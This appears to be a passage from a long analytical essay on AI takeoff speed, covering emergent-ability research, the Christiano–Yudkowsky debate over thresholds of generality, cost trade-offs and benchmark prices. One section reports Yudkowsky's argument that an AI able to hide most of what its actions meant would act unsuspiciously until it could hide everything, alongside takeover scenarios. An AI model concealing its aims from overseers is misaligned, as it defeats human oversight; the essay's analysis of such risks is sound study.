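| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a system's reliability on single steps rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, someone who tests it only on hundred-step tasks will see it go from almost never succeeding, to succeeding about a third of the time, to nearly always succeeding.

However, the table shows no single reliability at which the system becomes universal. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the system complete tasks about ten times longer. A jump in success on hundred-step tasks therefore follows a similar jump on ten-step tasks, and anyone tracking the shorter tasks could have predicted it.

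Real workers also notice and repair mistakes. Suppose the system that gets 90 percent of steps right checks each step, catches nine in ten of its errors, and redoes those steps until it finds nothing wrong. About 1.1 percent of its steps are then wrong instead of 10 percent, and its success rate on the hundred-step task rises from 0.003 percent to 33 percent, a more than ten-thousandfold increase. This is probably the best case for a threshold in this kind of work, because one skill improves performance on every long task at once. But even this skill comes in degrees, since a system can catch half its errors, nine in ten, or ninety-nine in a hundred.

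In 2018, Christiano thought that a normal person would fall below the threshold for open-ended learning if enough noise disturbed their thinking. If so, whether a mind can keep learning depends partly on how reliably it thinks.

Open-ended learning can be an example of a yes-or-no property that depends on a smooth quantity. It works like the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, with ideas in place of neutrons. If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas and *r* is below one, a single idea leads to 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, counting itself, before the process stops. That total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is one or more, the total has no limit. The line between a limited and an unlimited process is sharp, but systems just below it are already very productive.

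Systems just below and just above the threshold also take time to diverge. After fifty rounds of ideas, a system with an *r* of 0.99 has had about 40 ideas and one with an *r* of 1.01 has had about 64. After a thousand rounds, the totals are about 100 and two million. Those thousand rounds take 83 years if each takes a month because every idea needs an experiment, but less than a day if each takes a minute because the system only has to think. This simple model therefore supports the critic if progress depends on experiments, and the post if thinking is enough. In reality, *r* would probably fall as the easier ideas ran out.

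### Emergent abilities in language models

Researchers can look for thresholds directly in language models, because developers train models of very different sizes in much the same way. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term *emergent abilities* for abilities that smaller models lack, that larger models have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On many tasks, extra size seemed to make little difference until performance suddenly improved.

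Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of the sharpness came from the scoring. Most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under multiple-choice scoring or *exact match*, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a growing model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.95. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, but the share of completely correct answers goes from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer's group switched to scores that give partial credit, the results became smoother and easier to predict. Shah and colleagues review this work as part of their case for approximate continuity.

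Sparse data can create the same impression. If researchers test only five models across a range in which computation grows many thousandfold, a smooth rise may fall entirely between two of them. According to Shah and colleagues, in 2024 Ruan and colleagues revisited the abilities in Wei's study and were able to predict them accurately after all.

But a smooth score isn't always the relevant one. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and a program that is 95 percent correct may not run. Shah and colleagues admit this, and they add that researchers may be choosing the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. They also note that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smoother measure. So Schaeffer's argument explains why many jumps occur, but it doesn't show that anyone would have predicted them.

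Shah and colleagues put more weight on the size of the jumps. On most tasks with reported emergence, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. They searched for cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent and found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse. In both cases, training computation had grown about tenfold or more, an increase developers rarely make in a single step. Models of intermediate size might well have had intermediate scores.

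These studies mostly vary model size and keep everything else the same, which leaves out another source of surprises. A new way of prompting or further training a model can improve it at little cost. If outsiders find such a method for a widely used model, many people get new abilities at once, before anyone has tested whether those abilities are safe. Shah and colleagues mention this as a caveat, and it seems serious because the abilities appear without any change in model size.

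### Luck in training

A more recent study supports part of each side. Developers normally train one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a jump comes from size or luck. Training starts from random settings and presents the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the *seed*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

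In one paper's main experiment, researchers trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with few in between, depending on whether the model had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose much more smoothly. The jump occurred when successes began to outnumber failures, but the share of successful models had been rising all along.

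The same skill can look sudden to one researcher and gradual to another because whether a model learns it depends partly on the random seed used in training. Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the third size is the threshold. Another researcher, using different seeds, might put it elsewhere. In a simpler counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed gave a sharp jump as models grew and another gave a nearly straight line, with the same data and training settings.

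The researchers also found a real threshold. One-layer models added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never learned to add longer ones, however wide the models were. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so the visible breakthrough came at a larger size than the skill required.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, based on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct digit, and still found the two clusters. Strict scoring alone therefore doesn't explain them, which counts against the view that all emergence disappears with a better measure.

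They then turned to real language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in training | Result across 80 runs |
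|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

At the 10 percent mixture, the smaller model's results also split into two clusters on *loss*, a continuous measure of how much probability a model gives to the right answer. A statistical test indicated that the results were very unlikely to have come from a single cluster (p < 0.001).

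Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a model that jumps from the lower cluster to the bottom of the upper one has learned to answer with a valid letter, but may know no more about the subject. That skill makes its answers usable, but it is a long way from general intelligence. The models were also small, and in the Qwen experiments the researchers randomised only the last layers. Nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether its abilities split in the same way.

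If they do, a developer can take little comfort from the smooth average, because a company that trains one very large model sees only one outcome. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with a dangerous skill at the present size. Tests on the company's last model probably showed no sign of the skill, and the next model may have it fully. Zhao and colleagues point out that forecasting this requires estimating both the chance that a model acquires the skill and how good it would be if it did.

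### From one skill to generality

A sudden gain on one task adds very little to a system's generality, and even many such gains need not add up to a jump. Suppose a hundred skills each appear suddenly, but at different points spread evenly across five tenfold increases in computation. Each tenfold increase then adds twenty skills, so the system's range grows steadily.

Luck averages out in a similar way. If each of a thousand skills independently has a 50% chance of appearing in a training run, nearly every run will produce between 450 and 550 of them. Developers could then predict fairly accurately how many skills the next model would have, though not which ones.

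Both results would fail if the skills depended on one shared component. A thousand such skills would appear together or, if luck determined whether they appeared, a run would get all of them or none. We therefore need to know whether many skills jump at the same time. Zhao and colleagues studied one skill at a time, which leaves this open. Shah and colleagues offer some evidence, since researchers have predicted average scores over many tasks much better than scores on individual ones, as one would expect if the jumps are mostly unrelated.

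Shah and colleagues think the most convincing argument for a future jump is that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. *Chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, is a small precedent because it helps only models above a certain size. But that size is just where it begins to outperform direct answers, and the average performance of models that use it improves smoothly as they grow. Shah and colleagues also observe that other technologies have thresholds but still rarely progress in large jumps.

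*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* could be defended by arguing that every model in these studies was below the threshold, so their smooth averages don't show what happens when a model crosses it. That argument is consistent, but it would also rule out emergent abilities as evidence for the threshold, because the models that showed them were below it too.

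## The objection that designers aim at usefulness

Christiano can accept that generality has a threshold and still reject the shrinking-handicap argument, because his objection is about when AI would cross that threshold. Designers try to make AI systems as useful as possible and can choose which weaknesses to tolerate. If universality makes a system far more useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive one to get it. The first universal systems will therefore be slow, expensive or weak, and little will change when they cross the threshold. The large effects will come later, as developers make general systems faster and cheaper.

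Mobile phones developed in much this way. The first handheld models of the 1980s cost nearly $4,000 and had about half an hour of talk time. Landlines were better in almost every respect except portability, but some people wanted to make calls from anywhere badly enough to pay for it. Manufacturers sold portable phones before they could match landlines.

The shrinking-handicap argument does not account for designers choosing which properties to develop first. In the passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce, Christiano answers that designers would not leave the most valuable property until last.

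Christiano's claim applies only if universality is very helpful. If it isn't, designers may not prioritize it and it may come late, but then its arrival won't make AI much more useful. The argument for a fast takeoff needs universality to be very helpful and yet out of reach until late. That could happen if universality required a missing ingredient that no amount of effort could replace. Christiano thought this unlikely.

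### The trade-off frontier

One reader of the 2018 essay restated the objection in economists' terms, and Christiano confirmed that the summary was accurate. At any given time, developers can build many different systems. Some are pointless because another system is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The rest make up the *trade-off frontier*, the best available combinations of generality, speed and cost. The reader took Christiano to be saying that this frontier moves slowly and continuously, so nobody is likely to produce a system that is suddenly much better in every respect.

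Suppose one system does 60 kinds of task at a cost of 1 each and another does 100 kinds at a cost of 74 each. Both are on the frontier, since one is cheaper and the other more general. A system that did 80 kinds at a cost of 90 each would not be on it.

Christiano thought that the frontier already reached universality in 2018, at extremely low speeds. He said that his reasons were too complicated to set out in the essay and that his case did not rest on them. A system can be universal but too slow to be useful. An extreme example, presumably slower than what Christiano had in mind, is a program that tests every possible program, shortest first, and keeps whichever does best. It would eventually find an intelligent program if one exists, but there are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs of just 300 bits, the length of about 38 letters of text.

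Yudkowsky did not understand why Christiano made this claim. His best guess was that Christiano thought the argument for a fast takeoff depended on universality being hard to reach and arriving late, so showing that it was already available would refute the argument. That guess fits the shrinking-handicap argument well, because if people could build universal systems in 2018, only their speed and cost still had to improve. But the claim helps very little without some idea of how slow those systems would have been.

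### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 tasks, each worth 10 to buyers. A narrow system does 60 of them at a cost of 1 each, for a net value of 60 × 9 = 540. A general system can do all 100, but it costs 74 per task at first, and the cost halves every year. Buyers keep the narrow system for the 60 tasks it can do and use the general one for the other 40 once it costs less than 10 per task.

| Year | Cost per task of the general system | Total value if anyone can buy it from the start | Total value if nobody can build it before year 5 |
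|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 540 | 540 |
| 1 | 37 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 540 | 540 |
| 3 | 9.25 | 570 | 540 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 755 | 540 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 848 | 848 |

When buyers can get the general system from the start, it can do every task in year 0, but nobody uses it until it becomes worth buying in year 3. Total value never rises by more than about a third in a year. When nobody can build the system before year 5, total value stays flat for five years and then rises by 57 percent at once. Only the first case gives any warning, although total value ends at 848 in both.

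Real tasks vary in value, which makes the rise smoother. Suppose four of the 40 remaining tasks are worth 40 each, six are worth 20 each and 30 are worth 4 each, for the same total of 400 as before. Total value is then 552 in year 1, and 635, 728, 774 and 848 in the next four years. The buyers with the most to gain start paying two years earlier.

However, the rise is gradual partly because the narrow system already does so many of the tasks. If it did only 10 of the original tasks, total value would start at 90, reach 158 in year 3 and more than triple to 574 in year 4, even though the general system had been available all along and its cost had fallen steadily.

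Generality can also jump when usefulness does not. Suppose buyers can run only one of the two systems. Shortly after year 4, the general system's cost per task falls to 4.6, which makes it worth 540, the same as the other system, and buyers switch to it. The number of tasks their system can do then jumps from 60 to 100, but its value stays the same.

Christiano argues that evolution may be a poor guide to AI because it did not select for usefulness. He observes that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them, but he expects usefulness to improve smoothly because designers pursue it. This is not a reason to expect smooth change in generality, or in anything that depends on it, such as how dangerous a system is.

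### Buying generality in degrees

Designers will pursue generality early only if a poor version of it is useful, which depends partly on how easily people can catch the system's mistakes.

Suppose a task is worth 10, each attempt by a general system costs 1, and checking an attempt costs 2. If the system succeeds half the time, a good result takes two attempts on average and costs 6. If it succeeds 30 percent of the time, a good result costs 10 and the system breaks even. Above that rate, it becomes steadily more valuable. The system's unreliability acts like a higher price, as Christiano's objection requires.

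But suppose checking costs 9 because the checker practically has to redo the work. A good result then costs at least 10, however reliable the system is, and nobody gains by using it. Once people trust it enough to stop checking, the gain per task rises from nothing to almost 9. Weak general systems should therefore find buyers early for work such as programming, where tests catch many errors cheaply, and much later for work such as legal advice. Slowness has similar effects. A system that takes all night to translate a report may still be useful, but one that drives a car has to decide when to brake within a fraction of a second.

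Buyers might also pay for breadth, when the kind of generality that matters is the ability to learn an unfamiliar task without help. In the worked example, everyone knows the 100 tasks in advance, so designers could train a system on each. That would make the system broad without giving it this ability. Buyers would surely value the ability too, but a designer who can satisfy most of them with breadth has less reason to make the system slower or more expensive to provide it.

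### General systems and narrow tools

Buyers may not want one general system. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described such a future, which he called "Comprehensive AI Services". In his model, developers build separate systems for separate tasks, such as translating text or designing chips. AI also automates more and more of the research that produces these systems, so developing a new service becomes a service too. Eventually the collection can do almost anything, or quickly gain the ability to, but it need not contain a single general agent that pursues its own goals.

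The worked example can include such services if we suppose that developers can build a narrow tool for each of the remaining 40 tasks. Each tool costs 30 to build, lasts five years and costs 1 a year to run, or 7 a year in all. The general system becomes the better choice in year 4, when its cost falls to 4.63. If AI cuts the cost of building a tool from 30 to 5, each tool costs 2 a year, and the general system isn't the better choice until year 6. By then the narrow tools have raised total value to 860, and replacing the newer ones with the general system adds just 34.

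If Drexler is right, Christiano's prediction about designers fails, because they won't build generality into a single system early. Christiano's conclusion about takeoff could still hold, since narrow services would already have transformed the economy by the time a general system appeared. But that system would arrive late, when computers were powerful and developers could build many existing AI skills into it. If a single general mind could do something important that a collection of services could not, such as carrying out a long plan across many fields, its arrival might matter far more than we would expect from the extra 34.

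### Money and where it goes

Christiano's view also assumes that a great deal of money is already going into AI. Another $100 billion would double a field's total spending about ten times if the field had spent only $100 million so far, but just once if it had already spent $100 billion. A rich newcomer can therefore leap ahead much more easily in a field where little has been spent.

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected the total to reach trillions before the most powerful systems arrived, and thought the main limit would be a shortage of skilled people. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field had spent only $100 billion in its whole history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

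His essay makes the same point in terms of profit. Anyone who can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform it. The earlier investor would earn six months of enormous profits, so somebody should build that AI first.

This still allows some jumps. In the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, Christiano says he would not be very surprised if a technology that cost $1 billion a year to develop went from no profit to $1 billion a year. The developers could probably have released a worse version earlier, but they might not have bothered. He would be astonished if somebody spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year.

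Yudkowsky answers that total spending matters less than what the money is spent on. Companies might spend a trillion dollars on what looks like AI research while the decisive system is an odd prototype outside the mainstream. Someone could then spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He thinks important inventions often happen this way, and that Christiano assumes everyone knows the profitable path and acts on it at once.

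One commenter thought this overstated what a slow takeoff requires. Developers can keep finding secrets worth perhaps $1 billion each, and the total effect can still be fairly smooth. A slow takeoff only rules out a single secret so large that it takes AI from modest economic effects to nearly unlimited power. This seems a better way to put the disagreement, because people who expect a slow takeoff don't need to believe that AI research has no secrets left.

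### Systems that developers hold back

Customers can't reward a system that isn't for sale. If the developer in the worked example keeps its general system private until year 5, everyone else sees total value jump from 540 to 848, just as if the technology had not existed. Governments and the public get no warning, although the developer has had years of it.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect something like this. He thinks the first very powerful AI will be a research prototype, far ahead of anything ready for sale. Its operators might also keep its abilities secret to avoid unwelcome attention before it was strong enough for their purposes. And if the AI could hide only 95 percent of what its actions meant, it would have reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything.

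Christiano accepts part of this objection. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. He also expected usefulness to rise in steps whose size would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a product. His prediction of smooth progress therefore depends on developers releasing systems, or at least using them, soon after they can build them.

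How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology is moving. A two-month delay hides a fall in costs of only 11 percent if costs halve every year, but an eight-week delay would hide a sixteenfold fall if they halved every two weeks. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, described how takeoff could be fast without any jump in the underlying curve. If developers release new systems every two months and ability rises steeply enough near the human level, the first to release the next system might gain a decisive lead. He offered this as an intuition and did not consider himself a committed supporter of fast takeoff.

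### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed with more of Christiano's passage than his tone suggests. He found it very plausible that AI would first become universal while still weaker than humans. Even a chimpanzee's brain is extremely complicated, and he expected people to build general AI long before they tried to build anything that complex.

Yudkowsky objected that none of this establishes a slow takeoff. He argued that Christiano's own test requires AI general enough to double world output in four years, but not so general that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful when given more computation. This AI would also have to arrive about four years before AI that does become overwhelmingly powerful. He saw an "immense gap" between these requirements and the claim that the first general systems will be weak.

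A weak general system might not stay weak for long, because its developers might respond to an exciting result by giving it a hundred times as much computation. Christiano gives no reason in his passage why the system should then take five years to become extremely powerful, or why it should be useful enough during those years to double the economy.

Yudkowsky also repeated his point that the first general system, unlike early humans, might have vast skills from the start. He added that modern training methods can master any field that has large amounts of data or lets a system practise against itself. Developers could connect a young general AI to a system that plays Go at a superhuman level a day after receiving the rules, which humans do not do. The AI's general reasoning might at first be weaker than a chimpanzee's, but the whole system could still be formidable.

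Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system might have a huge impact before any system reached universality. He did not think this had to happen, and he doubted that such limited AI could get past regulation. He also thought it would make no difference in the end, because he expected the more powerful AI that followed to kill everyone.

A few days later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, discussed the same view with Yudkowsky in written comments. Tallinn described it as a "pit of generality", where an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to keep improving until the result is catastrophic. Yudkowsky thought this very probable for a sufficiently capable AI, unless people had managed to make it accept correction, and he thought the capability required was not very far above the human level. If he is right, AI could become universal early, while still weak, as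 Christiano expects, and a fast takeoff could still begin at a second, higher threshold.

How quickly developers could scale up the first general system depends on whether they accepted poor performance or high cost to get it. If it is weak because it is small and cost only $10 million to train, a hundred times as much is $1 billion, which a large company could find within months. If it already cost $10 billion, a hundred times as much is $1 trillion, and raising that sum and turning it into chips and power stations would take years. Christiano's objection covers both cases, but a cheap, weak first system leaves much more room for the rapid growth that Yudkowsky fears than an expensive one does.

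### What Christiano can answer

Christiano can fairly say that he wrote his passage to answer one argument for a fast takeoff, not to prove a slow one. For that purpose, it is enough if generality first appears in weak systems. Yudkowsky finds this plausible, so he accepts that crossing the threshold need not start a takeoff by itself.

Christiano also replies that if some prototype could rise to superintelligence in a day, there would have been an earlier system, years before, that could do it in a month, and that one would have taken off first. Everyone has the same incentives, so if a hundredfold increase in computation were so valuable, someone should already have tried a tenfold increase. This argument is persuasive if the earlier system existed for years. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be a slightly weaker predecessor but thinks it might come only hours or weeks earlier, and we can't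 tell which of them is right from what designers aim for.

Christiano can respond to the danger of combining generality with vast skills by pointing out that developers would already be selling narrower systems with those skills. He also thought a component was unlikely to help with general problem-solving without helping with the things people already use AI for. Developers would then have added a weak version of such a component to their existing products and seen what the combination could do. In 2021 he framed the question as whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a really big deal, and he thought they generally build it somewhat before.

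He has no comparable answer about speed. In the worked example, total value rises over several years because the cost of the general system is assumed to halve every year. If the cost fell from 74 to 2.31 in one year instead of five, value would rise from 540 to 848 in that year, even though anyone could have bought the general system from the start. The desire for usefulness gives designers a reason to build general systems early, but it doesn't determine how long those systems stay weak.

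In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano later suggested using AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must think that AI will earn relatively little before growth becomes explosive, but that could mean anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. Christiano treated each of the six tenfold steps in that range as equally likely. He guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which would rule out two of the six steps and should shift the odds towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion a year, four steps would be ruled out and the factor would be 3. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. If he had started from that figure, the chance would fall to 25 percent at $1 billion and to about 14 percent at $100 billion.

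A critic replied that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't require predicting anything about language models, because they may not be an early form of general AI. It was also obvious long ago that limited AI could earn $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone is worth about $60 billion and free translation programs were already in use in the 1990s. If the range starts at $1 billion instead, revenue of $100 billion covers only half of it, and the chance of a fast takeoff falls from one in three to 20 percent.

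The critic thought that general intelligence is the ability to work out how to do something unfamiliar, and that knowing how to do many things is not enough. Language models can invent a new idea or correct their own beliefs a little, but he thought they would go wrong if they had to repeat the process indefinitely. He found it plausible that a system that could keep going would become radically superhuman within about two years of researchers widely learning how to build one. If he is right, buyers have been paying for models that know how to do many things, and the kind of generality that could start a takeoff is not yet available.

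Christiano did not think anyone could have predicted that imitating human text would produce systems able to handle customer support or help software engineers. He was also unsure where the supposed divide between such systems and real general intelligence would lie. If AI kept becoming more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical that a fundamental divide existed, though he suspected that a determined person could keep denying that any of it was real thinking until the very end.

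## What developers have given up to make AI more general

Christiano's answer to the shrinking-handicap argument was also a prediction, and eight years of AI development are enough to check it. If he was right, developers should have accepted general systems that were worse, slower or more expensive than specialised ones, and the general systems should then have become cheaper. This is mostly what happened. But developers have made little progress on some of the abilities that make human intelligence general, and where they succeeded, the expensive first version sometimes became cheap in little more than a year.

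### Breadth at the expense of quality

When Christiano wrote, most developers trained a separate system for each task, such as translating text or telling favourable reviews from hostile ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task through in-context learning, but it did many of them badly by the standards of 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, when given 32 examples of each task. The best system trained specially for these tests scored 89. Even a specially trained version of BERT, a 2018 model about one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3, scored 69.

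GPT-3 would have been a poor choice for someone who only needed those tests done. OpenAI had accepted lower accuracy and a far larger model in return for breadth, as Christiano expected. It is less clear that OpenAI did so to meet demand for useful products, which was the reason he gave. GPT-3 was not very useful in 2020, and a company founded to build AGI might want breadth whether or not customers did. That motive would make general systems arrive even earlier than customer demand would.

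### The price of an unfamiliar puzzle

GPT-3 was broad, but generality also includes handling new tasks, which ARC-AGI-1 tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old ones helps little.

GPT-3 scored zero on the ARC-AGI test, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent four years later, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent. o3 is a *reasoning model*, which produces long chains of thought that take far more computation per answer. It achieved that score in its cheaper mode, with six attempts at each puzzle and an estimated cost of $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5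 percent, at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 a puzzle, remarked that "such generality comes at a steep cost".

Specialised programs could do about as well for much less money. A combination of cheap entries to a public competition scored 81 percent on a separate set of the puzzles. The general system therefore first reached this level at a much higher price than the narrow ones, as Christiano's argument implies. The comparison slightly favours o3, because OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the test's public training puzzles.

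| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Grok 4 | Mid-2025 | About 68% | About $1 |
| GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the last row comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Per puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a fiftieth as much as the cheaper o3 preview and about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people. Claude Opus 5 did about as well in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

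These prices are rough. On the day of the o3 announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noted a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and ARC Prize has changed its price assumptions more than once since. Developers also had a strong incentive to practise on a famous test, so the price of solving its puzzles probably fell faster than the price of solving unfamiliar problems in general.

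OpenAI did not sell the system that ARC Prize had tested. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored only 41 to 53 percent, according to The Decoder. OpenAI presumably thought its customers would prefer a cheaper model to one that was better at unfamiliar puzzles. A smaller model from the same month, o4-mini, scored 21 percent at about five cents a puzzle, while the older o1-pro had cost about $11 a puzzle for the same result. Designers who aim for usefulness will sometimes give up generality to save money, which Christiano's argument allows for.

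The years before o3 fit his view less well. ARC Prize argues that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to o3's score. If so, developers could not have achieved this kind of generality, whatever they gave up, until they learned to train reasoning models. The rise was not quite a single step, since o1, released a few months before the o3 preview, scored well above GPT-4o. Still, anyone who extrapolated from the GPT models would have failed to predict it.

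### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines what companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with records of how much text each model processed and produced on three tests: difficult science questions, competition mathematics, and repairs to real software. Among models on the trade-off frontier, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

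The estimated fall in price is 5.3-fold for the science questions, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold for mathematics. The estimate for software repairs is too uncertain to be of much use, because it is based on only 13 data points and its interval runs from a moderate rise in price to a more than thirtyfold fall. Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for a fall of about threefold a year.

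Christiano's argument doesn't establish how long general systems would stay expensive. The hypothetical general system above costs 74 per task, but buyers will pay only 10. If its cost halves every year, it will take almost three years to become worth buying. If its cost falls five- to tenfold a year, it will take ten to fifteen months. People would still get a warning from the expensive version, but not much time to act on it.

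Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* available model on these tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best performance costs ten times as much. Developers spent the savings, and much more, on making models better. Christiano's prediction requires this willingness to accept high costs, though these tests measure skill at particular subjects more than breadth of ability.

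Spending may account for much of the progress on the science questions. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models on the trade-off frontier at equal cost, the estimated yearly rate of improvement fell by about half. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. The science result also depends on which models are included, because adjusting for price made no difference among the seven that had set a new record on those questions.

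### General models against specialists

Programming contests allow a more direct comparison, because developers have tried both general and specialised systems on them. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming and added a strategy that its engineers had designed for the contest. The system, o1-ioi, worked on each scored part of a problem separately. It generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 out of 600, about the level of the median contestant.

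*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3. This time engineers did not divide up the problems or design an elaborate way of choosing between answers. o3 made about a thousand attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, it had learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with those of its faster solution.

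On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673, and its specialised version, o1-ioi, reached 2214. An early version of o3 then reached 2724 without the contest-specific strategy. The specialised system was ahead only briefly, although this was not a controlled experiment, since o3 had far more training than o1-ioi and more recent data.

In 2025 OpenAI didn't train a special model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Its combination of general models finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, The Decoder reports, and the strongest of these models had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) says a similar combination solved all 12 problems at the finals of a university programming contest that September, 11 of them on the first attempt. The best human team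 solved 11 problems.

Specialist models then came back in a different form. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of Nvidia's general models on solutions to past contest problems. The smaller model uses 3 billion parameters at a time and the larger uses 55 billion, so the smaller is much cheaper to run. The table gives their scores on the 2025 IOI problems with a single attempt.

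| Model | Before special training | After special training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (3 billion active parameters) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Larger (55 billion active parameters) | 45.5% | 50.7% |

With special training, the smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one did without it. A company that only wants contest programs could therefore save a great deal by giving up generality. But GLM 5.2, a stronger general model, scored 66 percent on the same test without this training, so specialisation did not make up for starting with a weaker model.

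Computation helped more. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that a freely available general model could reach gold-medal level by generating very many solutions and choosing among them. The 2026 system generates up to 200 programs in each of five rounds and uses the scores from one round to guide the next. This raised the larger model's score on the 2025 problems from 304 to 502. During the 2026 contest, a version with further adaptations scored 535 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

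These specialists only loosely fit Drexler's picture of separate services for separate tasks. They began as general models and trained on worked solutions from another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The smaller model alone trained on 1.2 million of these solutions. Developers now build the general system first, then specialise it to lower the price or improve performance slightly.

### What developers have not managed to buy

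Developers have put much of their effort into coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Their models still learn little from doing a job, remember little from one session to the next, and have nothing like a person's physical skill. Possible explanations are that customers didn't want these abilities, that the abilities were too expensive, or that nobody knew how to build them.

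Lack of demand is hard to believe as an explanation, because an AI that learned an employer's business over six months would be worth a lot of money, and so would a robot that could do a plumber's work. If demand really were lacking, Christiano's argument would still stand, though generality could still arrive late and in a jump.

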